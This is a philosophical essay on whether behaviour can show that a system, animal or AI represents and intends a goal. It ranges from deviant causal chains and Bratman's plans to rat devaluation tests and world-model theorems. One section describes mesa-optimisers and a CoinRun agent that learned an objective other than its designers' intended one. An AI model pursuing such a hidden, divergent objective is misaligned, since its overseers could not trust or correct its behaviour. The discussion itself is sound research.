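Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directed behaviour without appealing to representations, using two features that Tugby calls plasticity and persistence. A falcon's hunting is plastic because the falcon can reach its prey from many starting points, and persistent because the falcon changes course when the prey moves. A cat at an empty mouse hole displays neither feature, so the natural response is to add that the cat would have chased and caught a mouse if one had come out.

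This repair has counterexamples. Suppose a cat is waiting for a mouse, but if one appeared, the cat's owner would put down some salmon at the same moment and the cat would go for the salmon instead. The cat is still waiting for a mouse. Scheffler gave the opposite example, in which the cat would go to a bowl of cream if one appeared, but isn't waiting for cream. One can exclude the salmon case by supposing that the cat's psychological state stays the same when the mouse appears, but then the definition refers to what is going on inside the cat.

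Tugby suspects that such repairs will keep failing, and suggests that being directed at a goal is a real property of the cat that explains what it would do. Tugby's preferred candidate for this property is a kind of causal power, not a representation, so the missing mouse does not prove that the cat represents anything. But whatever directs the cat has to be there when the mouse isn't, and representations are the most familiar things that can be about something absent.

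### A cause that works in the right way

An inner state could be about the right outcome, and even cause it, without the person acting intentionally. Davidson, who had argued that a person acts for a reason only if the reason causes the action, raised this problem himself in "Freedom to Act" (1973). He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief cause the very movement that would get him what he wants, but he does not drop the man intentionally.

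Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Requiring an intention as well as a desire and a belief doesn't solve the problem. The Stanford entry on intention describes someone who intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, but the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. Forbidding intermediate steps doesn't help either, because every ordinary movement involves a series of events in the nerves.

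Some deviant chains go wrong only after the person has started to act, as when Louis accidentally ran over the uncle he was driving to murder. Requiring events to go roughly as planned can rule out such cases. The climber's case is harder because he hasn't started to do anything. A common proposal is that an intention must guide the movement as it happens. Suppose the rope snags on the climber's glove. If he were letting go on purpose, he would shake the rope free, but if he were only losing his grip from nerves, he wouldn't. This guidance is much like the feedback that Rosenblueth and colleagues described, except that an inner state sets the standard for the corrections. Philosophers still disagree about what guidance is, and some, including Anscombe, thought the whole problem hopeless.

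The climber is also a problem for the causal test of intention. If the other man were already safely off the rope, the climber would have no alarming thought and his hands would stay closed. His behaviour changes once the outcome is guaranteed, so he appears to pass the test for what Ward and colleagues call behavioural intention, even though he did not intend to let go. They could reply that their theorem applies only to robustly optimal agents, and he is not one. But no real person is, so the test could give the same wrong result for anyone. To avoid this error, an investigator would have to find out how the thought led to the movement.

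### Intentions as plans

Davidson at first hoped to explain intentions entirely by desires, beliefs and actions. He later accepted that people can intend things they have not begun to do, such as reviewing a book they have not opened. He then identified an intention with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable.

Michael Bratman objected that people can choose between options they consider equally good. A donkey between two identical bales of hay needs to pick one. If intending meant judging that a bale is at least as good as any other, the donkey would intend to eat each bale first. So deciding must involve something more than this judgement.

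In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argues that intending to do something involves a commitment that merely wanting to do it does not. If a man decides on Monday to fill the water tank on Thursday, he has settled the question and doesn't reconsider it before then unless something unexpected happens. The decision gives him new questions to answer, such as where to find a spare pump handle, and he fills in his partial plan as Thursday approaches. It also limits what else he can rationally intend. He can want both to pump and to go fishing on Thursday, knowing that he can't do both, but he can't rationally intend both. Nor can he rationally intend to fill a tank that he believes someone has taken away.

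According to Bratman, people need such states because they often have no time to think when they have to act, and because their projects depend on their own later actions and on other people. A neighbour can arrange to be at home on Thursday only if the man is likely to stick to his plan.

Critics have mostly attacked the idea that people ought to keep their plans consistent. If deciding to do something gave a person an extra reason to do it, people could make foolish decisions reasonable just by making them. Bratman therefore denies that intentions are extra reasons. But if the only argument for sticking to plans is that it usually helps, it is unclear why anyone should stick to a plan when it doesn't. Bratman later answered that certain combinations of attitudes are irrational, such as intending an end, believing that some step is necessary for it, and not intending the step. A person can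 escape that combination by giving up the end. Even if Bratman is wrong that people should meet these standards, he could still be right that intentions settle questions about what to do and prompt planning.

Another of Bratman's arguments matters more for measurement, because it suggests that one can aim at something without intending it. Someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and each game has a target. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, and the player knows this. Aiming at both still makes sense because it improves the chance of hitting one. But if the player intended to hit each target, those intentions would conflict with the player's belief that hitting both is impossible. Bratman concludes that the player intends only to try for each target, and that a "guiding desire" steers each hand.

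If Bratman is right, the player's left hand is highly goal-directed and an inner state guides it towards the target, yet the player doesn't intend to hit that target. Hugh McCann replied that this introduces too many states that are nearly intentions. He thought it simpler to say that the player intends to hit both targets and that the demand for consistency has exceptions. McCann's description is closer to how people talk. On either view, guidance of the hand differs from commitment to a plan, and a score for how well the left hand tracks its target measures neither.

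Bratman's theory fits quick actions less well. Someone who catches a ball thrown unexpectedly does so intentionally, but has no time to make a plan. Bratman accepts that some intentional actions may involve no intention. A mouse's dash for cheese may be more like the catch than like a planned action, such as filling a tank on Thursday.

### What makes a state represent a goal

Bratman describes what an intention does in a person's thinking, but he doesn't explain what makes a state of a brain or machine represent filling a tank. Helping to fill the tank can't be enough, because a man's heartbeat also helps and doesn't represent anything.

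In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske used the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass to show that a cause can have a meaning that makes no difference to its effect. The words she is singing mean something, but the glass would have shattered whatever they meant. A representation has to affect behaviour because of its content, and Dretske thought that learning could bring this about. Suppose some state of a mouse's brain usually occurs when food is on the left. If turning left in that state leads to food, learning connects the state to the turn because of what the state indicates. From then on the state has the function of indicating food on the left, and it can misrepresent where the food is. Dretske also tied desires to learning. Hunger counts as a desire for food because it is the condition in which getting food strengthens whatever behaviour led to it.

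Ruth Millikan also relied on functions, but she based them mainly on evolution. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), a thing's function is roughly what earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. A thing can have a function it rarely performs. For example, a sperm's tail has the function of getting the sperm to an egg, although nearly all sperm fail. A directive representation has the function of bringing about what it represents, by guiding some other part of the system that uses it. This account answers Scheffler's objection because the cat at the empty hole can be in a state whose function is to get it a mouse, whether or not there is one.

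A drawback of Millikan's view is that what a creature intends depends on its history. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact copy of him. The copy would move and talk as he did, but it would have no history, so its states would have no functions in Millikan's sense and it would intend nothing. Many people find that hard to believe. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, keep the idea that representation requires a standard of error, but derive the standard from how an organism currently maintains itself rather than from its ancestry.

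Most of this work concerns states that describe the world. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (2026), the philosopher Zina Ward (not the Ward of the causal definitions of intention) considers states that direct behaviour. Ward begins with "triggers", which reliably produce a particular behaviour and represent nothing. For example, when a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, it makes a muscle contract. Describing the firing as a command to contract would add nothing to the causal explanation.

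A state in the part of the brain that prepares movements can make a monkey grasp an object with different fingers, from different starting positions, and with adjustments if the object is slippery. The movements vary but the outcome is the same, so describing the state as representing a grasp explains how the monkey manages to grasp things in so many conditions. Similarly, a person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on the time and how much cash they have.

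Ward therefore proposes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome, so that small changes in the state lead to small changes in the outcome.
2. It could bring about that outcome through different behaviours.

The first condition excludes the brain activity that keeps people balanced, which helps someone throw a ball but is not specifically about throwing. The second excludes the motor neuron and the heart, each of which has only one way to do its job. This second condition requires only that the state *could* work in different ways. A state that has always produced the same grasp still qualifies if it would have produced a grasp with other fingers after an injury.

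The proposal distinguishes between the two mice that get the same score in the grid. If one inner state would make the first mouse run, climb or dig, depending on which would get it to the cheese, that state represents getting the cheese. The second mouse's smell reflex would keep it pressed against any barrier in its way.

Ward also explains why flexible behaviour isn't enough by itself to show that a system represents goals. On one reading of a theory by Carolyn Price, a movement shows this if it serves different functions on different occasions, as raising an arm can be a greeting or a way to shade one's eyes. But a bacterium's tail moves it towards food on some occasions and away from danger on others, and the bacterium might be too simple internally to represent either. Ward's criterion is whether a single state produces the various behaviours.

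In a rival tradition, a signal counts as more of an instruction the more tightly it determines what the receiver does. Ward replies that researchers in this tradition assume the signal represents something and ask only what kind of content it has. Using their criterion to test for representation would make every heartbeat count as an instruction to the blood to deliver oxygen.

Ward's conditions do not distinguish intentions from other directive representations. The state that prepares a grasp meets them, but nobody would call it an intention. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, points out that people also have goals they can only hope for, such as a sunny day. So a represented goal may be necessary for intending, but something like Bratman's commitment is needed too.

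Shea (2026), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that agents must also have some unity of purpose. Shea calls the behavioural pattern "outcome-directedness" and reserves "goal-directedness" for systems with real internal representations. A system needs some coherence to score well on a behavioural measure, because one that keeps undoing its own work doesn't fit the pursuit of any goal very well. But a system can represent goals internally without being coherent in this way. Someone at a buffet may want both to eat a great deal and to keep the respect of friends. If they kept switching between acting on these two desires, they would achieve neither, however clever each step was.

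Shea concludes that an account of agency based on inner representations must include mechanisms that keep goals in a fairly stable balance. Bratman's demand that plans be consistent describes one such mechanism. The requirement cannot be strict because, as Shea acknowledges, people often act incoherently.

### Testing for a represented goal in rats

Animal psychologists can test whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. The test is necessary because an animal can learn to do something useful without representing what the action is for. According to the oldest theory of habit, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, but does not become part of what the animal has learned.

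Castelfranchi describes an intermediate case in which a driver brakes automatically at a red light and expects the car to slow down. If the car slows, the habit gets stronger, and if it doesn't, the driver is surprised. The driver represents the outcome, but the red light triggers the braking, and the expectation is used only to check the result. A system with a true goal starts by comparing the goal with the world, and when it finds a mismatch, it looks for an action to remove it.

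In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for calling an action intentional, each paired with an experiment. The animal has to act because of something like a belief that the action causes the outcome, and because of something like a desire for the outcome.

To test for the belief, the experimenter changes what the action does. Wayne Hershberger (1986) put chicks in an apparatus where a bowl of food moved away twice as fast as they walked towards it, and came towards them twice as fast as they walked away. The chicks had to walk away from the food to get it, but they kept chasing it. A chick running to its food in ordinary conditions looks purposeful and would score highly for goal-directedness. Hershberger's result suggests that the chick runs towards food whether or not doing so gets it any.

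To test for the desire, the experimenter changes how much the animal wants the outcome. In an experiment C. D. Adams published in 1982, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets, some making 100 rewarded presses and others 500. Adams then removed the lever and gave the rats pellets. Soon after they ate, Adams injected half of each group with lithium chloride, which made them ill. The others were also made ill, but at a different time, so they did not come to dislike the pellets. Adams then returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

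The test had to be run without pellets because, if the lever had still delivered them, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. Without pellets, it had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing produced pellets and that pellets were now bad. The rats with 100 rewarded presses did so, since those that had become ill after eating the pellets pressed less than those that hadn't. Among the rats with 500 presses, the illness made no clear difference to how much they pressed, although it had put them off the pellets. They had apparently begun by pressing to get the pellets and ended up pressing out of habit.

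Before the illness, the well-practised rats would have scored at least as high as the others on a measure based on success. More practice made them better at getting pellets, but it also made their behaviour depend less on whether they wanted the pellets.

The sick rats might have come to dislike the box, the lever or moving about. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla (1985) addressed this possibility by training rats to perform two actions, each of which earned a different food. After the experimenters made one food unpleasant, the rats did less of the action that had earned it and carried on with the other. A general dislike of the box would have reduced both actions.

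Bernard Balleine and Dickinson (1991) found that after a single bout of illness, rats went on pressing at the normal rate until they had tasted the food again and found it unpleasant. Representing an outcome therefore seems to be separate from knowing how good it currently is, and a rat that represents the outcome can still fail the test because it lacks that knowledge. The effect of practice is less general than it once appeared. Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people through longer training.

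Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan (2005) described the two kinds of rat in terms of two kinds of learning program. One kind stores a number for each action, based on how much reward the action has brought in the past. If a pellet loses its value, the number for pressing stays the same until the program presses again and gets less reward than before. The other kind stores what each action leads to and works out the value when it has to choose, so it can stop pressing as soon as the pellet loses its value.

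The devaluation test resembles the one in which Ward and colleagues guarantee an outcome to see whether a system still acts, except that Adams made the pellets worthless instead of giving them away. The devaluation test also controls what the animal can learn and when, which makes it better evidence about what is inside the animal. But it is still a test of behaviour, and someone who doubts that any behaviour could show that an animal has a representation will want to know what else could produce the result. Passing the test also would not show that a rat has anything like the man's plan for Thursday.

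### Objectives inside a system and objectives inferred from it

AI researchers have drawn a similar distinction for trained neural networks. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. By this definition, a bottle cap isn't an optimiser, even though its designers optimised it to keep water in a bottle.

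Training a network searches for a policy that does well on the designers' objective. The resulting network might be a set of useful reflexes, or it might carry out a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call the second kind a mesa-optimiser and the objective it uses in its search a mesa-objective. They contrast this with a system's behavioural objective, the objective its behaviour appears to optimise, which is roughly what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer.

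Everything has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap. For things that don't optimise, it may just be "do whatever it in fact does". MacDermott and colleagues let the investigator exclude utility functions of this kind. When they search for the utility function that best predicts a policy, they estimate a behavioural objective. The system might have a different mesa-objective, or none.

The difference matters when the situation changes. A system's behavioural objective in training summarises what it did during training. If the system has a mesa-objective, that objective will also shape what it does in a new situation, perhaps with as much skill as before. The CoinRun program that ran past the coin had learned something other than what its designers wanted, but we can't tell from its behaviour whether it was searching for ways to reach the end of the level or had just learned to run to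 the right.

This definition of an optimiser is narrower than most philosophers' idea of a represented goal. Ward's conditions don't mention search, and a state could guide a hand to a cup without comparing alternative movements. A system can also meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition without having an intention in Bratman's sense. A simple chess program represents what counts as a good position and searches for moves that lead to one, but it may start from scratch at every turn, so it may have an objective but no settled plan.

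### Whether representation is too cheap

Ward considers the objection that if represented goals are everywhere, requiring one for intention excludes very little. A motor neuron meets its muscle at several points, so one could say that it has several ways of making the muscle contract. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and one could count those as different behaviours with the same outcome. By dividing behaviour finely enough, one could count almost any trigger as a representation.

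Ward sketches two replies. The first is that the purpose of an explanation determines which differences count. Physiologists rarely care at which point a neuron released its chemical signal, so for them the neuron has one behaviour. The second is that two behaviours are different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently. Ward admits that the first reply makes representation relative to what someone is trying to explain, and that the second may be circular.

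The first problem is serious for anyone who hoped that represented goals would be more objective than Dennett's. Philosophers commonly defend talk of representations by saying that it explains things a purely causal description does not, and Dennett defends the intentional stance in much the same way. An interpretivist could say that the represented goal is just another interpretation, applied to part of the system rather than the whole.

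Dennett's criterion still differs from Ward's, because it has to give the same answer for any two systems with the same policy. Ward's criterion concerns a particular state that an investigator could in principle find, alter or remove. Two systems with the same policy can differ in whether they contain such a state, even if describing it takes some judgement. For example, it may be unsettled whether a cat's state represents a mouse, some food or a small moving animal, but that doesn't cast doubt on whether a state of the cat guides its behaviour.

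Simple devices are less of a problem for this view than they appear. Ward denies that the arms of a Watt governor, which controls the speed of a steam engine, represent how far the valve should open, because they can move the valve in only one way. By the same reasoning, the dial of an ordinary thermostat doesn't represent a warm room. Dennett's improved thermostat, which could also shop for fuel, might well contain a state that does. If so, Dennett and Ward would agree about the improved device, Dennett because attributing goals to it successfully predicts its behaviour and Ward because of its inner state.

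The more serious objection may be that the criterion is too strict. Neuroscientists often describe states as motor commands or goals without checking whether those states could produce the outcome in another way. Ward accepts that scientists would have to drop many of these descriptions, and argues that they are already unsure when to use the word "represent". That is a reasonable defence of a proposal for reform, but it means one can't cite a neuroscientist's use of the word as evidence that a brain state meets Ward's conditions.

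### Anscombe's alternative

Anscombe would have rejected the search for the right kind of inner cause. If asked why he let go, the climber might answer that the thought had frightened him. That answer gives a cause but not a reason for letting go, so the question "Why?" in her special sense does not apply, and the act was not intentional. Anscombe denied that an act carries out an intention by being caused by it. In her view, an agent's practical knowledge of what he is doing and why is the "cause" of the action only in the sense that it makes the action the kind of thing it is.

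This classifies the climber correctly without any theory of deviant chains. But suppose he later lies and says that he let go to save himself. For Davidson, the fact that makes his answer false has to be about what caused the movement. Someone who follows Anscombe can reply that it is about the order of the action, in which each step is for the sake of the next. But the single opening of a hand has very little order of this kind.

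Michael Thompson has used the way people explain actions to give new support to the view that intending is an early stage of acting. People say "he is pumping because he intends to fill the tank", but just as naturally "he is pumping because he is filling the tank". They also say "he intends to buy a handle because he is repairing the pump". An action can therefore explain an intention as well as another action, which would make sense if the view were right. Thompson adds that people always intend to *do* something, which would be odd if an intention were an attitude to a state of affairs, as a belief is.

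Defenders of the inner state can answer the second point. If an intention is a representation that guides what it represents, it has to represent something that can be guided, and an action in progress can be. The first point is harder to evaluate. Any theory has to explain why the two kinds of explanation go together, but the Stanford entry on intention argues that nobody has shown that a theory of mental states can't.

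Some intentions also don't seem to be the beginning of an action. Someone can decide today to blink at three o'clock tomorrow without having to do anything in the meantime. Someone who buys flour and eggs to bake next week has prepared to bake but hasn't started baking, and the law sometimes treats preparing a crime differently from attempting one. Thompson could answer that being "on the way" to an action can require very little. But if it can require only having decided, it is hard to see how his view differs from saying that the person is in a certain state of mind.

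The walker who has taken a wrong turn is the best example in support of the view that intending involves an inner state. She is aiming at a shortest walk home that, like the cat's mouse, doesn't exist, and her steps don't lead to it. Her intention still explains why she chose this street and why she will turn round when she reads the sign.

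## Whether behaviour alone can show that a goal is represented

The climber let go without intending to, and the walker who took a wrong turn intended to follow a route she was not on. One might hope that anyone who watched them for long enough would notice. But a short argument suggests that for some systems no amount of watching would be enough:

1. A score calculated from a policy is the same for any two systems with that policy.
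2. A system that plans its moves and a system that looks them up in a table can have the same policy.
3. Whether a system intends something depends on how it produces its behaviour, so a planner might intend to get the cheese when a table does not.
4. Therefore no score calculated from a policy is enough to establish that a system intends something.

The measures based on compression and entropy are scores of this kind, which is why the mouse with only a smell reflex scored as high on MEG as the one that represents getting the cheese. Two other mice illustrate the second step. One works out how likely it is to get the cheese by going each way, then goes the better way. The other uses a two-row table, "if the cheese is on the left, go left" and "if the cheese is on the right, go right". Both score 0.69 on MEG.

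A high score on a behavioural measure is not enough to establish that a system has an intention, but it could be good evidence of one if most systems that score highly are planners. Similarly, a high temperature is evidence of flu but does not establish it. Whether most high scorers are planners depends on what else could have produced the behaviour. There are many more alternative explanations for the behaviour of a mouse with two moves than for that of a system that can hold a conversation.

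### Extending the argument to causal tests

Causal tests use more than one policy, because they depend on what a system would do if its surroundings changed. Ward and colleagues describe an adaptive system by a "policy oracle", a rule that gives the policy the system would adopt after each possible intervention. Their test for behavioural intention uses no other information about the system. So the first step of the argument still holds if we replace "policy" with "policy under every intervention", and the second step holds too if a table can copy a policy oracle.

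For the mouse on the ice, a very small table is enough. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p, and the cheese is on the right with probability q. A planner that knows both numbers goes right when pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) is more than one half. This happens exactly when p and q are both above one half or both below it. The following table therefore gives the planner's move in every case except ties:

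| Does the mouse usually end up on the side it chose? | Is the cheese usually on the right? | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Right |
| Yes | No | Left |
| No | Yes | Left |
| No | No | Right |

A mouse with this table passes every test that changes the ice or the usual place of the cheese, including the double change that seemed to rule out luck. An experimenter could make a change that the table has no row for, such as adding a wall. But someone could add that row too, and the argument is about a table with a row for every intervention on the experimenter's list.

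Kenton and colleagues could answer that the planner adapts, whereas a fixed table never does. Supporting that distinction requires looking at how each chooses its move, because the planner's rule is fixed too.

An experimenter could tell the two mice apart by changing something inside them. Making the planner dislike cheese would change its move in all four cases, whereas rewriting one row of the other mouse's table would change its move in only one. This is a good test, but it does not rely on behaviour alone, because the experimenter has to find the preference or the row before changing it.

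### The premise that interpretivists reject

Interpretivists such as Dennett reject the third step, that intention depends on how a system produces its behaviour. On their view, the planner and the table are two ways of building a mouse that wants cheese, just as a spring and a battery are two ways of powering an alarm clock.

This is easy to accept for a mouse with two moves. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a much more capable table. Suppose a team of programmers lists every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It would converse as sensibly as a person for an hour, but Block thinks it would have no more intelligence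 than a toaster, and that all the intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'.

Such a machine would also pass the test that Ward and colleagues gave GPT-4. If its programmers had written the conversations for a player trying to make the judge say "banana", the machine would hint at yellow fruit until the judge said the word, and then stop. But at every turn it would only match strings of letters. The only state that would persist from one hint to the next, and lead to a different hint when the last one failed, would be the record of the conversation so far.

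The usual reply is that nobody could build this machine. If the judge could choose from only a thousand remarks at each turn, a table covering thirty turns would need 10^90 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block anticipated this objection. He was arguing against the claim that intelligence consists in a capacity for sensible behaviour, and a machine that is merely conceivable can be a counterexample to a claim about what intelligence is.

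Block seems right about that, but the reply still matters to questions of evidence. No table could hold an hour of open conversation, so holding such a conversation is excellent evidence that a system is not a table. In practice, the same-policy argument therefore matters most for simple systems whose tables are easy to write, such as the mouse, whose table has four rows. For complex behaviour, the remaining doubt is whether the system is neither a table nor a planner.

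### Strong play without search

Orseau and colleagues gave AlphaGo's policy network as an example of an "entirely reactive" system that still invites the intentional stance. The network takes a board position and gives a probability to each possible move. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used the network to suggest promising moves and then searched through the ways the game might continue. Silver and colleagues (2016), who built AlphaGo, reported that a version of the network without any search won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations for each move.

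Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, later trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict how Stockfish, a leading chess program, would rate each move. They used about 15 billion ratings from ten million games. The network then played whichever move it rated highest. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It could not have done this by memorising answers, since chess has roughly 10^44 possible positions and most games soon reach one that nobody has played before.

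So a program can play skilfully in new positions without explicitly searching. It is less clear how the network chooses its moves. "Reactive" means that its move depends only on the current position, but this is also true of a planner that starts afresh every turn. A network with many layers might compare several continuations before choosing a move, and finding out whether it does requires examining its internal computations.

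When the chess network was winning overwhelmingly, it gave several moves the highest possible rating and sometimes switched between them without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues attribute this to the network's lack of memory of its past moves, which kept it from committing to one plan. They fixed the problem by letting Stockfish choose in such positions. A player with an intention of the kind Bratman describes would have settled on one way of winning and stuck to it. The network would have scored highly for pursuing a win, yet its behaviour alone was enough to suggest that it lacked a settled plan, which is much easier than showing from behaviour that a plan is present.

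### What a robust agent must know

A system's behaviour can tell us something about what is inside it. Some recent theorems show that if a system does well across enough changes in its environment or enough goals, its policy must contain a lot of information about the world.

The theorem Ward and colleagues cite comes from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). It concerns an agent that observes part of its surroundings and makes one decision, which doesn't affect those surroundings. A doctor who sorts patients by risk is in roughly this position. The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the surroundings. It also assumes that after any of a large set of changes to them, the agent knows what has changed and still chooses well. These changes include setting any variable to a fixed value, shifting its values, or doing either with some probability.

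If the agent always chooses the best option, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its utility, including variables the agent never observes. This holds except in finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects how much outcomes vary but not how good they are on average. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, one can still reconstruct an approximate model, which may lack some weak causal links.

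The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose the mouse has to guess which side the cheese is on, and the cheese is on the right with probability q, which the observer does not know. An experimenter tells the mouse that she will move the cheese to the left with probability r and otherwise leave it alone. The cheese then ends up on the right with probability (1 − r)q. If q is 0.9, the mouse should go right until r reaches 0.444 and left after that. An observer who sees the switch can calculate q, because the two sides are equally likely at that point. This means (1 − r)q = 0.5, so q is 0.5/0.556, or 0.9. Richens and Everitt show that enough switches of this kind reveal how all the relevant variables affect one another.

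They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to choose well after such changes. They conclude that a robust agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. So a doctor who makes good decisions on a new ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment must know roughly how that treatment affects the diseases and their symptoms.

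### What a general agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another stays the same over time. Richens and colleagues call these probabilities a world model.

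The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions accordingly. A goal might be to reach a certain state, to reach several states in order, or to do either one thing or another. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues then give a procedure that estimates any transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

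√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The agent doesn't have to be very good. If P is 0.75 and the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 101 subgoals, the error is at most 0.087. With up to 1,001 subgoals, it is at most 0.027.

The procedure gives the agent goals that amount to bets. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) restates the proof in a form that the icy mouse can illustrate. Suppose the mouse can be given instructions, and each time it chooses a side, it ends up there with probability 0.75. It is told to try going right ten times, returning to the middle after each try. It must also use its first move to bet on whether it will end up on the right at most r times or more than r times. It succeeds if it completes the tries and wins the bet.

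For r = 7, the chance of more than seven successes is 0.53, so the best agent bets on "more". For r = 8, the chance of at most eight is 0.76, so it bets on "at most". An agent that always bets correctly would switch between 7 and 8 only if the probability of success were between about 0.74 and 0.84. With a hundred tries, the corresponding range would be about 0.01 wide. A less reliable agent may bet wrongly when the chances are nearly even, which makes the estimate less precise.

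The result depends on goals that take more than one step. If every goal is about the next state, a perfect agent only has to know which action is most likely to lead there, not how likely it is to do so. Richens and colleagues prove that in this case the agent's policy places no useful limits on the transition probabilities. The mouse that chooses once between left and right has a one-step goal, so the theorem gives no reason to think it has a model of its environment.

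The theorem is also limited to agents that do reasonably well on every goal up to a certain depth. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a version that requires only good average performance and also covers agents that choose partly at random. Cifuentes also proves that the conclusion holds for agents that randomise, and reduces the number of goals they have to handle.

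Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, explain why such changes are necessary. They prove that, for any success rate, a suboptimal agent that chooses using only its current state and goal will fall below that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Their procedure uses the agent's choices to infer a range for the transition probability, then checks whether the true probability lies within it, so someone must already know the true probability. Choices alone can't distinguish an agent that knows how slippery the ice is from one that is confidently wrong about it.

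### Whether a model of the world includes a goal

The same-policy argument still holds for systems that do well across enough goals. The theorems show that such systems must contain a world model, but they define "containing" a model by what one can work out from the policy. The proofs don't depend on what is inside the system, so they apply equally to a gigantic table that gives the right move for every situation and goal. An observer could question the table in the same way and recover the same probabilities. Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

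Nayebi's result comes closer to showing an inner state, because it covers agents that cannot see everything. Suppose the mouse sees the cheese go behind one of two screens and later has to bet on where it is. Its memory has to differ depending on which screen it was, or it will often bet wrongly. Nayebi proves limits on how often an agent that bets well can confuse situations that call for different bets, so the agent's memory must distinguish them. This is a conclusion about the inside of the agent, but a complete recording of everything it had seen would distinguish those situations too. The requirement also covers only the distinctions that the goals test, as Nayebi notes.

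These theorems also fail to establish a represented goal for a more basic reason. A model of the ice is meant to match how things are, like the detective's list in Anscombe's example, whereas a represented goal is like the shopper's list. Knowing how the ice works would be just as useful to a mouse that wanted to avoid the cheese. Richens and Everitt emphasise that the same causal model can be used with any utility function, so two agents with identical world models could have opposite aims.

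The procedure of Richens and colleagues does not discover the goal either, because the person using it has just given that goal to the agent. They compare it with two familiar problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their procedure derives a world model from a policy and a goal.

This does suggest one way a general agent must differ from the simple mouse. If a system pursues whichever goal someone gives it, something in it must carry that goal, or its behaviour could not depend on the instruction. Whatever carries "get to the right-hand square" leads to different moves on normal ice and on very slippery ice, and a different instruction leads to a different outcome. That is close to what Zina Ward requires of a directive representation. By this standard, even a table might contain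 a directive representation if it had a separate set of rows for each goal and a switch to select between them. The two-row mouse has no such switch, because its goal never changes.

The theorems make it more likely that very general agents represent their goals, at least in Ward's undemanding sense. They do not show that such an agent is committed to its goal in the way the man who plans to fill the tank is, because the agent in the theorem switches goals as soon as it receives another instruction.

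### Intentions that score low

A system might score highly on a behavioural measure of goal-directedness without intending anything, and a system can also intend something and score close to zero.

Rajcic and Søgaard imagine that the grid contains no cheese. They point out that every mouse then scores zero, which is also the highest possible score, so every policy is equally good. They conclude that wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing the cheese, and that the definition is too permissive because it makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

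The case is a good one, but it shows a slightly different problem. MEG gives a score of zero both to a mouse that is searching desperately for cheese and to one that doesn't care, when neither can get any. Zero means no evidence for the goal, even when no higher score is available, so the definition does not credit either mouse with wanting cheese. But the searching mouse can have a state whose function is to get it some cheese. MEG does not measure this because the score depends on what the mouse can actually achieve. Scheffler's cat at the empty hole illustrates the same problem.

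An investigator can sometimes avoid this problem by including trials with cheese. If the mouse goes to the cheese whenever there is some, and searches in the same way when someone has secretly removed it, the trials with cheese provide the evidence. This method doesn't work for the alchemists, since nobody can run a trial in which the philosopher's stone exists.

In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases, a stone replaces the mouse. It cannot move, so doing its best to get the cheese is the same as doing nothing. They accept that MacDermott and colleagues may already have dealt with this case by proving that nothing is goal-directed towards an outcome it cannot affect. A score of zero also seems right for the stone, since nothing else about it suggests that it wants cheese. But a paralysed person would score zero for the same reason, even though they might very much want to reach the other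 side of the room.

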